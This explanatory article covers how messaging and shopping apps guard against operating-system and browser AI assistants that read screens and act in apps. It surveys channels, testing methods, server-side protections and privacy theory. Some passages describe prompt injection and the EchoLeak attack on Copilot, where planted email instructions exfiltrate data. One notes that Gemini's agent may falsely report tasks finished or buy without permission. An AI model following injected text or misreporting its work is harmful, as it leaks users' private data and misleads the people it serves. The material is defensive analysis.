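# How apps and websites defend users against the AI features of their platforms

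## What platform AI features read, and why apps object

Operating systems and web browsers, the platforms on which apps and websites run, now include AI assistants that read what is on the screen and, in some cases, tap, type and order things in other companies' apps. These platform assistants include Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini. Some developers connect their apps to them, while others try to keep them out. Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit, now restricts phone assistants from capturing its chats, and Amazon, Walmart and various financial institutions are putting up barriers against AI bots, according to SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026).

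### Where encryption stops

Suppose Ana sends Ben a message on Signal. Her phone encrypts the text, Signal's servers relay it, and Ben's phone decrypts it. This is end-to-end encryption, in which only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. Neither Signal nor anyone tapping the network can read them. But Ben's phone has to show him the decrypted text. If he then asks the phone's assistant about what is on his screen, the assistant reads Ana's message too, unless something blocks it.

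The operating system can access the same screen content that Ben sees, so an AI built into it can read that content without breaking any encryption, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026).

Signal always depended on the phone in this way. Ben could photograph his screen, and a malicious operating system could have copied it at any time. But screen reading is now an ordinary feature that operating system makers ship and advertise. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), writes that such features undermine the app's ability to "independently guarantee privacy". Her argument is mostly about independence. Signal's guarantee used to rest on its open source code and formally verified encryption protocol, both of which outsiders could inspect. With an assistant on the device,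 the guarantee also depends on what Apple or Google does with a captured screen, which Signal cannot control.

### Why the platform can see what it displays

An operating system controls a device's display, storage and network connection, and every other program works through it. To show a message, an app sends the operating system the text and images to draw, and the operating system combines the windows of all open apps into one picture. It therefore holds everything on the screen in readable form. An app can request that a window be left out of screenshots, but the operating system determines what that request covers. Google, Apple and Microsoft make the three major consumer operating systems, which Whittaker calls "the oceans in which Signal, and other applications, must swim".

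A browser is an app that runs on the operating system, and it is also the platform for websites. Because the browser interprets a site's code and draws the page, an AI feature inside it can read the page's text directly and press its buttons. A shop that sells through a website therefore depends on two platforms, the browser and the operating system, and either may have an assistant.

Accessibility services offer another way to read an app's contents. These are programs that are allowed to read and operate other apps so that disabled people can use them. A screen reader, for example, reads every button label and message aloud to a blind person and presses whatever the person chooses. Operating systems allow this once the user grants a permission. A company that makes an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions for someone) but owns no operating system can use the same kind of access.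 Whittaker names Meta's Muse as an agent that asks for deep permissions during setup, and objects that many such agents use accessibility settings as a "skeleton key". Apps cannot simply block this access, because screen readers depend on it too.

### The features

Microsoft's Recall came first. It runs on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with special AI features. Microsoft's *Manage Recall* says that it takes a snapshot of the screen every five seconds while the content is changing. The PC stores and analyses the snapshots locally, and the user can later find a document, image or web page by describing it. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* compares this to a private "photographic memory". Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 but withdrew it before its planned release, after security researchers criticised it. Micro Center's *Microsoft's Copilot+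 Gets Ready to Remember Recall* says that Microsoft announced changes to the unreleased feature on 27 September, and Android Authority (2024) reported that it gave a preview that November to Windows Insiders, who test Windows early. Microsoft launched Recall generally in 2025. Users of the reworked version have to opt in, and Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* says that the feature encrypts the snapshots on the local drive and does not share them with Microsoft or anyone else. Signal began blocking Recall in May 2025.

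Apple released Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, in beta on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27 and its other new operating systems. Apple (2026) describes a feature called personal context understanding, which searches the user's messages, emails and photos, so a user can ask for the restaurant that a friend recommended or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Another feature, Onscreen Awareness, answers questions about whatever is on the screen. In Apple's example, a user receives a text about a potluck dinner, works out with Siri what to bring, and saves a recipe in the Notes app. Siri AI can also carry out actions inside apps, such as drafting an email or sharing a set of photos.

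The October update to iOS 27.2 let Siri AI also draw on photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemail and Safari browsing history, according to the Chinese-language *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026). Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Thorin Klosowski grants in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (2026) that the new Siri is far more powerful and arguably more useful, "at the cost of deeper access".

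Google announced Gemini Intelligence, its set of AI features for Android, on 12 May 2026. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Mindy Brooks, 2026) described Android as changing from an operating system into an "intelligence system" that works proactively to get things done. *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (Matthew McCullough, 2026) told app developers that the device would anticipate what the user needs and the app would deliver the experience at the right moment. This would move the decision about when a person needs an app from the person to the platform.

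Gemini reads the screen through a setting called Intelligent Screen Context. When the setting is on, Gemini infers from a user's question when to look at the screen, and it can use both the on-screen text and a screenshot. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* gives the example of a user asking what the image on the screen is. The feature works only in English. Android Authority reported in February 2026 that when Gemini shares a split screen with an app other than a browser, it takes a screenshot of the neighbouring window and blacks out its own part of the picture.

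Gemini can also operate apps, through a beta feature called screen automation. A user can tell it to book a ride to the airport, reorder a coffee or put milk and eggs in a grocery cart. Gemini then opens the app on the device, in what Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* calls a virtual phone environment. It works through the screens in the background, and the user can watch, stop it or take over. The feature currently covers selected apps on a few Pixel and Samsung models, for adults in the United States and Korea. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to, works only in apps the user allows, and should ask for confirmation before it buys anything.

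Agents built into browsers do the same kind of work on websites. Google planned to bring one, auto browse, to Chrome on Android in late June 2026 for routine web tasks such as reserving parking, according to GizChina's *Google Turns Android Into an AI Agent*. Google also offers Gemini Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks in a live web browser. Browser agents and system agents are becoming harder to tell apart. On 19 November 2026, Google began rolling out similar abilities to operate a Mac, according to Hillary Keverenge's *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (2026).

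Developers control some of these routes more than others. Siri's personal search covers a third-party app only if its developer connects the app to Spotlight, Apple's search index. Gemini also has a list of connected apps, which does not include Signal because Signal does not support the connection. But AI features can read the screen without the developer's cooperation, because even an app with no integrations has to display its content. This helps explain why so much of the dispute is about screenshots.

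A messaging company chooses whether to put an AI assistant into its own app, but it may have no say in whether the platform adds one. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, discusses the first kind, in WhatsApp and other services that advertise end-to-end encryption.

### Observing and acting

Apps object to platform assistants on two grounds. The assistant obtains data that the app was trying to keep among certain people, and it acts within the app by pressing buttons, sending messages and spending money.

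Signal objects almost entirely to AI features observing chats. Whittaker argues that a captured chat goes to whatever local database or remote server the agent is using, where Signal can no longer control it, and that this "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation". She treats Recall, Siri AI and Gemini as versions of one problem. All three read the screen, but they differ in what happens afterwards. Recall takes snapshots without waiting for a question and keeps them, so a message that its sender had set to disappear could survive as a picture on the recipient's PC. Apple says in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* that a request to Siri AI may run on the device or go to Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, which do not store the data or make it accessible to Apple. If that is right, those servers capture a chat without storing it.

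Signal could still make two objections. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, points out that many AI features need cloud processing, so messages from a secure app may leave the device without the user's knowledge. Whittaker objects that protections of this sort let the platform's owner decide how much privacy anyone gets. This objection does not depend on Apple or Google misusing the data.

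An app may object to an AI feature acting in it even when nothing on the screen is confidential. A shop's product page is public, for example, but the shop may still care whether a customer or a piece of software is filling the cart. Google warns that screen automation can tap the wrong item, report an unfinished task as finished, or complete a purchase without the user's permission. Google says it designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before purchases, so the last of these would be a failure of that design. Google also tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including its mistakes, but this does little to help a restaurant that has already cooked the wrong order.

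The two objections overlap because an agent has to read a screen before it can operate it. The screen automation permission covers both, letting Gemini "read and interact with other apps' screen content". Reading can also cause an agent to act wrongly through prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text in the content it reads as though it were an instruction. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites the programmer Simon Willison, who warns that an assistant can be tricked into giving away private data if it has a "lethal trifecta" of abilities, namely reading that data, taking in untrusted content and transmitting information.

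Researchers at the firm Aim Security demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. They planted instructions in a single email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, it followed the instructions, and the data leaked through an image that loaded without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. This weakness is a problem for a messaging app because private data and untrusted content appear in the same window, and anyone who can write to Ben can put text in front of his assistant.

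Still, a builder should treat the two separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A confirmation step before each purchase would not have kept Ana's message from the assistant, and an app that hides its chats from screenshots still has to decide whether an agent may place an order.

### The parties

Ben, the user, owns the phone, turned the assistant on, and benefits when it works. In agent design he is called a principal, a party on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. He has a real interest in the assistant, which any account of blocking has to consider. Nolan (2025), in *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat*, quotes Whittaker as saying that "no one wants AI in their messaging app", but reports that appetite is mixed, with some interest in translation and summaries.

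Ana is an affected third party because the assistant handles her words without any instruction from her, and she may not know it exists. Apple's own examples show that her position is ordinary. A friend wrote the text about the potluck, and another friend recommended the restaurant. In the launch announcement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), Siri searches a user's messages for what a relative suggested doing on a visit. Apple presents this as a convenience for the phone's owner, but it also means that the assistant handles the words of the people who wrote to that owner, which is what Signal objects to.

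Signal, the app developer, made a promise to both Ana and Ben, but it controls only its own code and not the system beneath. Apple, Google and Microsoft each own a platform and make the assistant that runs on it, so each decides which defences apps may use to keep out its own product. Tech Policy Press observes that users tend to treat an assistant as a personal tool, although it belongs to a corporation that controls access to the data.

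The remaining party is the maker of a third-party agent, such as Meta with Muse. The agent works through permissions that the user grants and competes with the platform's own assistant for the same access. Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union, arguing that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to user data. If Apple is right, an app there would have to deal with every assistant its users install, as well as the one that came with the phone.

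## Finding out what an assistant can reach and where the data goes

A developer who wants to keep an assistant out of an app needs to know how the assistant gets the app's content. Blocking screenshots does not stop an assistant from reading a message in a notification, so the developer may annoy users with the block and still leave the more important route open. The platforms' documentation is often unclear about which routes an assistant uses, so someone has to test. Where the content goes next also matters, because processing a message on the recipient's phone exposes it to fewer people than sending it to a server in a data centre.

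### Five channels

An assistant can receive content through screen images, a structured description of the screen, notifications, files on the device, and the search index and functions that an app offers the platform.

To get a screen image, the platform captures what is on the display, and a model identifies the text and objects in it. Google's Intelligent Screen Context and Apple's Onscreen Awareness can both work this way. Apple also uses the name Visual Intelligence, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). The image includes everything visible at that moment, such as the name at the top of a chat and the other person's messages, but nothing that was off screen.

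A user can trigger a screen capture by accident. Lodge (2025), in *Android AI UX is great until it leaks your data*, describes checking his balance in the Monzo banking app on a Pixel 8. He rested his thumb too long at the bottom of the screen and opened Circle to Search, a Google feature for looking up what is on the screen. He tapped the wrong place while trying to dismiss it, and Gemini's response included his balance and where he had last bought something. Lodge is a professional security tester, and until then he had mostly not considered it a vulnerability for an app to allow screenshots.

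Platforms also maintain a structured text version of the screen, which lists each element's type, wording and position, for example a button labelled "Send" or a message reading "See you at eight". Screen readers use this text, and so can an assistant or a third-party agent that has the user's accessibility permission. It may contain more than an image of the screen does, because apps add descriptions that aren't visible, such as the meaning of an icon. A block on images may leave this text available, so images and text need separate tests.

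To show a notification, an app passes text to the platform, which displays it and may keep a history. Ana's words can reach the platform this way even if Ben doesn't open Signal. On Android, the Google app can have access to notifications, and EFF advises people who don't want Gemini to read them to revoke that access in the phone's settings. Apple lists notifications among the sources for Siri Suggestions, a feature that learns the user's habits. Apple says this learning happens on the device.

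An app can also offer content to the platform on purpose. It can add items to the search index so the user can find them from the phone's search field, and it can register functions, such as "send a message", that the assistant calls without using the app's on-screen controls. These functions carry data in both directions between the app and the assistant. If a user tells Siri to send a WhatsApp message, Siri has the text and the recipient's name before WhatsApp encrypts the message.

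Files are the hardest channel to assess. They include an app's database, saved attachments, backups and exported chats. Phones keep each app's private storage away from other apps, but not from the operating system. Whittaker warns that agents could retrieve content from the file system even where Signal has blocked screenshots, though she does not report having seen it happen. On a Mac, a user can give a program access to large parts of the disk. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* advises people to avoid AI tools that process their messages if they cannot assess the risk.

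| Channel | What the app's developer controls | What the user controls | What the platform's owner controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen images | Whether to ask for a capture block | Whether screen reading is on | When to take an image, and what a capture block covers |
| Structured description | The labels and text of each element | Accessibility permission for other programs | Which programs and assistants receive the description |
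| Notifications | How much text each one contains | Previews and notification access | Delivery, storage, and its own assistant's access |
| Search index and app functions | What to offer, if anything | Per-app exclusion, where the platform has it | How the assistant uses what apps offer |
| Files on the device | What to store and whether to encrypt it | File permissions, exports and backups | The separation between apps, and its own access |

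Developers have full control only over the search index and functions. Elsewhere, they can withhold content, but this usually makes the app less useful. For example, a notification that reads "New message" is less useful than one that includes the message. The platform's owner decides what happens to anything the app does display or deliver.

### Testing with planted phrases

A developer can find out which channels are open by planting a different made-up phrase in each and checking where the phrases turn up. Because the test deliberately lets data leak, it should be run on a spare device, with accounts that contain no real conversations. The developer should also record the device model, software versions, language, region and assistant settings, because any of these can change the result.

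1. Invent the phrases and plant each where only one channel can carry it. Draw "the copper heron leaves on Tuesday" as a picture with no text label, so that only a screen image can reveal it. Put another phrase in the accessibility label of an element that has no visible text, and send a third only in a notification. Add a fourth to the search index, return a fifth from an app function, and write a sixth to a file that the app never displays.
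2. Plant one more phrase somewhere the assistant can certainly look, such as an email in an account connected to it. If the assistant cannot find this one, the test is not working and the other results mean little.
3. Question the assistant without typing any of the phrases, because a typed phrase goes into the assistant's own history and contaminates later searches. Ask while the app is open, again after closing it, and again the next day. Start a new conversation each time and repeat the questions, since a model's answers vary.
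4. Search the device's storage, the account's online history and the network traffic for the phrases.
5. Turn on the defence, plant new phrases and repeat everything. An index or the assistant's memory may still hold the old ones. Check at the same time that a screen reader can still read the app.
6. Run the test again after each update to the operating system.

Reading network traffic takes the most skill. The tester sends the device's connections through a proxy, a program that decrypts the traffic using a certificate installed for the purpose and then passes it on. Many system services reject such certificates because they use certificate pinning, which means they accept only the certificate or key that their maker chose for that server. The tester then has to alter the running program to remove the check. This is practical on a Mac, but on a phone it usually takes a device on which the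 tester has already disabled some of the system's protections.

A positive result is easy to interpret, since a model is unlikely to mention a copper heron by chance. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the assistant may have the phrase but fail to retrieve it, or may not have checked the screen before answering. When Lodge checked what had happened to his accidental search, he found that Gemini could not read back what Circle to Search had picked up. The screenshot was also missing from his Google history, but the history did hold the text of such searches, which he would have missed if he had only questioned the assistant.

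A text search of stored files or network traffic can also miss a phrase that is there. It will not find words that exist only as pixels in a saved picture, or as the lists of numbers that some search indexes make from text. Programs also compress and encode the data they send, so the tester has to reverse this before searching.

A test can miss leaks on every channel if the assistant's features are unavailable in the tester's region. *No Siri AI in EU* (2026) quotes a statement in which Apple says that developers in the European Union cannot test or use the new Siri AI features for their apps on iOS 27, although users there can have Siri AI on the Mac. A developer testing an iPhone app in Berlin would find no leaks, but the app's users in Canada could still be exposed to all of them. Companies also switch features on gradually from their servers, so two identical phones in the same room can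 behave differently.

### What investigators found

Whittaker writes that Signal's developers spent considerable time over several months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS to learn what happens when the AI systems access an app's data. She complains of "a significant lack of documentation" and says that without clear specifications it will become harder for Signal to protect people. She lists screen reading, the file system, notifications and programming interfaces as routes that a developer should be able to close, but she does not report what the investigators observed on each. Her post is therefore good evidence that a capable team could not learn from the documentation how the assistants handle app data, but weaker evidence of what the assistants do.

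*AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) gives far more detail. Yoav Magid of Lumia Security, which sells tools for monitoring AI use in businesses, presented the study at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. He studied the older Siri on a Mac running macOS Sequoia with Apple Intelligence (Apple's set of AI features) turned on. He describes intercepting Siri's traffic with a proxy called mitmproxy, then disabling the certificate pinning in Siri's process with Frida, a tool for changing programs while they run.

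Magid began with "Hello" and "What is the time right now?", which produced no network traffic. Asking Siri about the weather sent data to two servers, one for dictation and one for search. The search data contained the coordinates of the café where he was working and a list of weather apps. One of these was a Windows app inside a virtual machine, a simulated second computer running on the Mac. When he asked about email, Siri sent a list of his email programs. He also found the title of a confidential document from the Notion app, sent with the metadata about audio playback.

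With the pinning disabled, Magid could also read the data for the dictation server, which included the names of open apps. When he asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message, the data also included the message's text and the recipient's phone number, encoded in base64, so a plain text search would have missed them. This continued after he turned off the setting that let Siri learn from WhatsApp.

Magid then blocked Siri's connection to Apple's servers and sent another message, which went through. The Mac had evidently worked out the app, the recipient and the text without them, so the upload was not needed to send the message. This result covers only messages that a user sends through Siri. Magid did not find Siri uploading messages that people typed in WhatsApp itself.

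CyberScoop (2025) noted in its report on the talk that none of this went through Private Cloud Compute, the protected servers that Apple advertised for its AI features. In his slides, Magid lists Writing Tools, which rewrites text, as sending data to Private Cloud Compute, and lists no data sent for Image Playground, which makes pictures. A user who spoke to Siri could not tell which servers handled a request or which of two privacy policies applied to it.

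Magid reported the issue to Apple in February 2025. In March, Apple acknowledged it and said it would work on a fix. In July, Apple told him that it was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence but a result of how third-party services such as WhatsApp used SiriKit, the toolkit for connecting apps to Siri. Magid had seen the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage. He then built a messaging app directly from Apple's SiriKit documentation, and Siri sent that app's messages to Apple too. This makes it hard to blame WhatsApp for misusing the toolkit. Magid does not claim to know what Apple did with the messages after they arrived, which the traffic cannot show.

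Apple has since changed the arrangement, and Siri AI can use Private Cloud Compute. In the version of its Siri privacy page dated 26 October 2026, Apple says that without Siri AI, requests do not go there and Siri processes them on the device whenever possible. Apple also now discloses some of what Magid found. The device may send Apple the names of the user's contacts and installed apps, under a random identifier that Apple says it does not tie to the user's account. It also sends the location if the user has turned that on for Siri.

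Apple's page does not make clear whether the text of a dictated WhatsApp message still goes to an ordinary Apple server. A developer whose app accepts messages from Siri should repeat Magid's test on the current system, including the step where he cut the connection.

### Hardware meant to hide data from its operator

Much of the argument about platform assistants now concerns what happens to data that leaves the device. A server normally has to decrypt data to compute with it. de Alfaro and colleagues describe an exception, fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add two encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This method keeps data as confidential as end-to-end encryption does, but is still far too slow for AI models.

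The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer meant to hide data even from the computer's operator. The processor encrypts this part's memory and stops other software on the server from reading it. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the company running the chip is then separate from the company securing it, such as Intel, and from whoever controls the data.

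The phone also has to verify that it is connected to such an environment and not to an ordinary server impersonating one. In a process called attestation, the environment's hardware computes a checksum, called a measurement, of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The phone verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only that environment can decrypt it.

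Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* restates the five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation means that a server uses the data for the request and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees are ones that the technology imposes, so that they do not rest on company policy.
- No privileged runtime access means that staff have no special way into a running server, even to repair it.
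- Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency lets outside researchers check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, and Google's Titan chip checks that each machine starts up unmodified. A Siri request can now run on the device, on Apple's servers or in Google Cloud (9to5Mac, 2026). Apple uses Google Cloud for the most demanding work, including "agentic tool-use", so tasks in which an assistant handles several apps at once are among the most likely to run there. Apple says that it keeps complete control of the software and that its devices will trust only software it has approved.

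Outsiders have had less to check in the new arrangement than in the old one. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple planned an updated security guide for later in the year and had not said which Google Cloud regions it uses. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asks how developers and users can verify where a given request was processed. A developer who has promised customers that data stays in one country needs to know this.

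Google announced its own counterpart, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's chips in isolated hardware, and Google says that even its staff cannot read the data. The system is separate from Apple's use of Google Cloud. Google introduced it for particular features of its Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings, so an ordinary question to Gemini about the screen may not go through it.

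These systems make the planted-phrase test harder. To help protect the data from the server's operator, the phone encrypts the request for the protected server before sending it. A proxy therefore shows where the request went and roughly how large it was, but not the text. To see the phrase, the tester has to read it inside the assistant's process before encryption.

### Does the hardware settle the matter?

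WhatsApp's owner, Meta, uses trusted execution environments for AI features such as chat summaries. The security firm Trail of Bits audited that system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes how some of these issues defeated attestation. The server loaded certain configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used these files to load code that copied every message to another server, and the phone would still have received a valid measurement.

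The server's attestation also included nothing to show that it was fresh, so an attacker who broke into one environment once could save its attestation and keys and reuse them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by tying each attestation to a random value from the phone's connection. In total, it fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partially fixed four. It chose not to fix eight minor ones and gave its reasons.

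Trail of Bits concludes that trusted execution environments can support private AI features if the builders are rigorous, and that the flaws it found were in the implementation. That seems fair, but the firm also expects other systems to repeat these mistakes. The audit gives some reason to trust WhatsApp's system as it stood after the fixes, but it also suggests caution about systems that haven't had a comparable audit.

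The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, targets the hardware. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its motherboard slot, and must also compromise the core of the server's operating system. According to the account Schneier quotes, the attack takes about three minutes and defeats the current protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Two attacks from the previous month worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

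The attacker needs physical access to the server, which Schneier says is exactly what this hardware is supposed to guard against. The operator of a data centre always has that access, and the environment is meant to hide the data from the operator. In a comment on Schneier's post, a reader called Rob Stubbs says the main benefits are protecting data from malicious software on the same machine and proving which code is running. He calls the technology valuable as one layer of defence among several.

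The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, argues that this is not enough for secure messaging. Users need three things to be true at once: data cannot leave the machine, the software is what they expect, and attestation proves both. If someone extracts the signing key from a single server, they can make any computer look like a protected one, and phones will encrypt messages to it. The ACLU thinks the most likely attacker is an insider at Meta, or Meta itself under pressure from a government. It also objects that Meta has promised source code for only some components, and that a language model is hard to audit even if Meta publishes everything. It notes that WhatsApp's setting for extra privacy stops everyone in a chat from using the chat's messages for AI features.

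*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a short companion post, says that anyone who really wants AI in a chat should run the model on their own device. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also regard processing entirely on the device as less concerning. They compare trusted execution environments with end-to-end encryption. Such an environment replaces part of encryption's mathematical guarantees with trust in a chipmaker, an operator and a good deal of software.

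Apple says that it does not rely on the processors' protections alone, and that it keeps a permanent, checkable record of every Google Cloud machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole Intel's signing key still could not pass off a fake server. I expect these measures to help less against someone who attaches a device to a genuine machine in the record, because preventing that depends more on the physical security of Google's data centre than on signatures.

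*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* also defends trusted execution environments by noting that Signal itself relies on them for contact discovery, the step that finds which people in a user's address book have the app. This shows that Signal sees some value in the hardware. But contact discovery handles phone numbers on a system that Signal chose, whereas an assistant may send whole conversations to one that Signal did not choose.

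In *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) says the system is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading the data on their servers, but he worries about what an agent does with the data afterwards. He imagines an agent planning a business dinner, which learns from private messages that a guest called Mike has an allergy and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, the agent has to query a search engine or another model, and it may include more of these facts than the task needs, which would leak private information even if the protected server worked perfectly.

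A commenter under Green's post replies, without giving sources, that Siri AI coordinates requests on the device, that its models cannot access the public internet, and that general knowledge comes from an index Apple maintains. Apple says on its privacy page that Siri can use the web to answer some requests, and that Apple stores search requests made through Siri to improve its products unless the user turns this off. Apple does not say there how much of a private message could end up in such a request.

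A developer can also test for this by setting up a website that the assistant needs for a task. The developer puts two facts in a message, one that the task requires and one that it does not, and then checks the website's logs for both. This detects only what the assistant sends to that site, and the developer cannot see a search company's logs.

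## Deciding whose wishes a block should serve

A test with planted phrases can show that an assistant reads Ana's messages on Ben's phone, but not whether Signal should stop it, since Ben may have asked the assistant to read them. A developer who blocks an assistant favors some people's wishes over others', and should be able to say whose and why.

### Who has a stake when an assistant reads a screen

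Ben is a principal of his phone's assistant, since it acts on his behalf and gives weight to his instructions. Ana, who gave it no instructions, is an affected third party.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but also involve other people. They call someone in Ana's position a non-user. She does not operate the assistant, but it may hold information about her, pick up her voice in a shared room, or act in ways that affect her. They also note that the usual format for sending a conversation to a language model has a single "user" role for human input. Ana's words therefore reach the model as part of Ben's input, and an assistant may even treat another person's speech as its user's own.

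If Ana writes "please keep this away from any AI" in a message to Ben, she is asking Ben. His assistant should not just obey her text, because an assistant that followed instructions in incoming messages would be open to prompt injection. Her wishes have to reach the assistant another way, or someone has to act on them for her.

Now suppose that Ben's phone belongs to his employer, and he asks the assistant to summarise a Signal group. This one request involves at least five parties:

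- Ben wants the summary.
- Ana and the other members wrote for the group. Some of them may not want their messages to go further, while others may use the same assistant themselves.
- Signal wants to keep its promise that only the participants can read a chat, because its reputation depends on it.
- Apple wants its assistant to be useful in every app.
- The employer may want the assistant off so that company secrets stay on the phone, or it may want a record of everything its staff write.

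Ben and Apple are both principals, since the assistant works for Ben under rules that Apple sets. The employer is also a principal if it manages the assistant's settings. AI companies publish rules on how their models should rank principals, the parties whose instructions a model weighs. Signal is not a principal, so the assistant treats Signal's capture block as an obstacle rather than an instruction.

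The literature also uses "third party" in the opposite sense. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines it as anyone who is neither the sender nor an intended recipient of a message. By this definition, Apple is a third party to Ana's message, whereas in the other sense Ana is a third party to Ben's dealings with Siri.

### One agent with several principals

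The economics paper *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) uses that name for situations in which one agent's choice affects several principals who want different things. Common agency may be delegated, as when competing manufacturers give the same broker the task of selling their products. It can also be intrinsic, as when two levels of government tax the same firm and each tries to influence what it does. Ben's assistant has features of both, because Ben delegated tasks to it by turning it on, while Apple had power over it from the start.

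In the model, the principals simultaneously and without coordinating each announce a schedule of payments that depends on the outcome. They can see the outcome but not what the agent did. The agent cares only about the total offered, so any principal can cancel out the others' payments and substitute a different total. In equilibrium, no principal gains by doing so.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that the principals always pay the least that would induce whatever action the agent takes, but that action may be a bad one for them. Under the standard assumptions, with a risk-averse agent whose behaviour responds smoothly to rewards, principals acting separately do worse than a united group unless the united group would lose nothing from being unable to observe the agent. When the hidden action is effort, J principals tend to get too little of it, because each weighs only 1/J of the benefit against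 the full added cost.

Suppose that more careful handling of data would be worth 100 in total to five principals and would cost 30 to bring about. The five would pay for it if they acted together, but each principal acting separately in effect compares its own benefit of 20 with the full cost of 30 and does not pay. This example simplifies the model, but it suggests why an assistant with several principals may be careless even though all of them would prefer it to be careful.

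The theory fits assistants only loosely, because their principals mostly steer them with settings and instructions. It also leaves Ana out, because it counts only the payoffs of parties who can offer the agent something. Ben, Apple and the employer could coordinate perfectly on an arrangement that suits all three and exposes her. A developer who wants to take Ana into account needs a different standard.

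### Judging a flow by its setting

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that does include her. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum (2004), proposes judging how information is gathered and spread by the norms of the setting. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where the information may go. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example that it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary.

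*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) describes an informational norm by its actors (the subject, sender and recipient), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. Suppose Ana messages Ben that she is being treated for depression. Ana is both subject and sender, Ben is the recipient, the information concerns her health, and the transmission principle is "in confidence". If Ben's assistant sends the screen to a server, the subject and the information stay the same, but the message has another recipient, and the terms have changed from confidence to whatever Ben's phone settings allow.

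A new flow that breaks a norm may still be justified, so Nissenbaum compares it with the old one in three layers. She looks first at the benefits and burdens for everyone affected, then at wider values, such as whether those benefits and burdens are shared fairly. Finally, she asks whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. If lax access to medical records keeps people from seeking treatment, both they and others suffer, and health care no longer serves its purpose. Friendship could suffer in the same way if people confided less because their friends' phones read their messages.

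Many people think of privacy as control over information about oneself. Nissenbaum treats control as only one of many transmission principles, which also include "as required by law" and "sold". In screen reading, Ana and Ben each have some claim to control the message, and a theory based on control alone gives no obvious way to choose between them.

Nissenbaum also argues that "context" should mean a social sphere, such as health care or family life, and not a technology or a company's business model. If the platform defined the context, Google could make screen reading appropriate by announcing that Android now works that way.

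The theory is weak here because assistants are new. Nissenbaum herself says that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life, and friends may disagree about whether it is rude to ask an assistant to summarise their chat. The developer still has to choose a default before any norm has settled.

### The argument for blocking by default

Whittaker defends Signal's decision to block capture unless the user turns the block off. Her case can be set out as four premises:

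1. The people who sent the messages expected only the participants to read them.
2. Capture adds a recipient.
3. The other participants have not agreed to this, and the phone's owner cannot agree for them.
4. The developer can act for all the participants at once.

One objection to the premise about expectations is that Ana knows Ben can copy her message, photograph it or read it aloud. Knodel and colleagues answer a similar objection, that built-in AI is no cause for worry because a user can already paste a message into ChatGPT. They reply that pasting is one person's deliberate act, whereas a product with a built-in assistant encourages users to disclose messages routinely. A messaging company that adds such an assistant also undermines its own promise not to process the messages.

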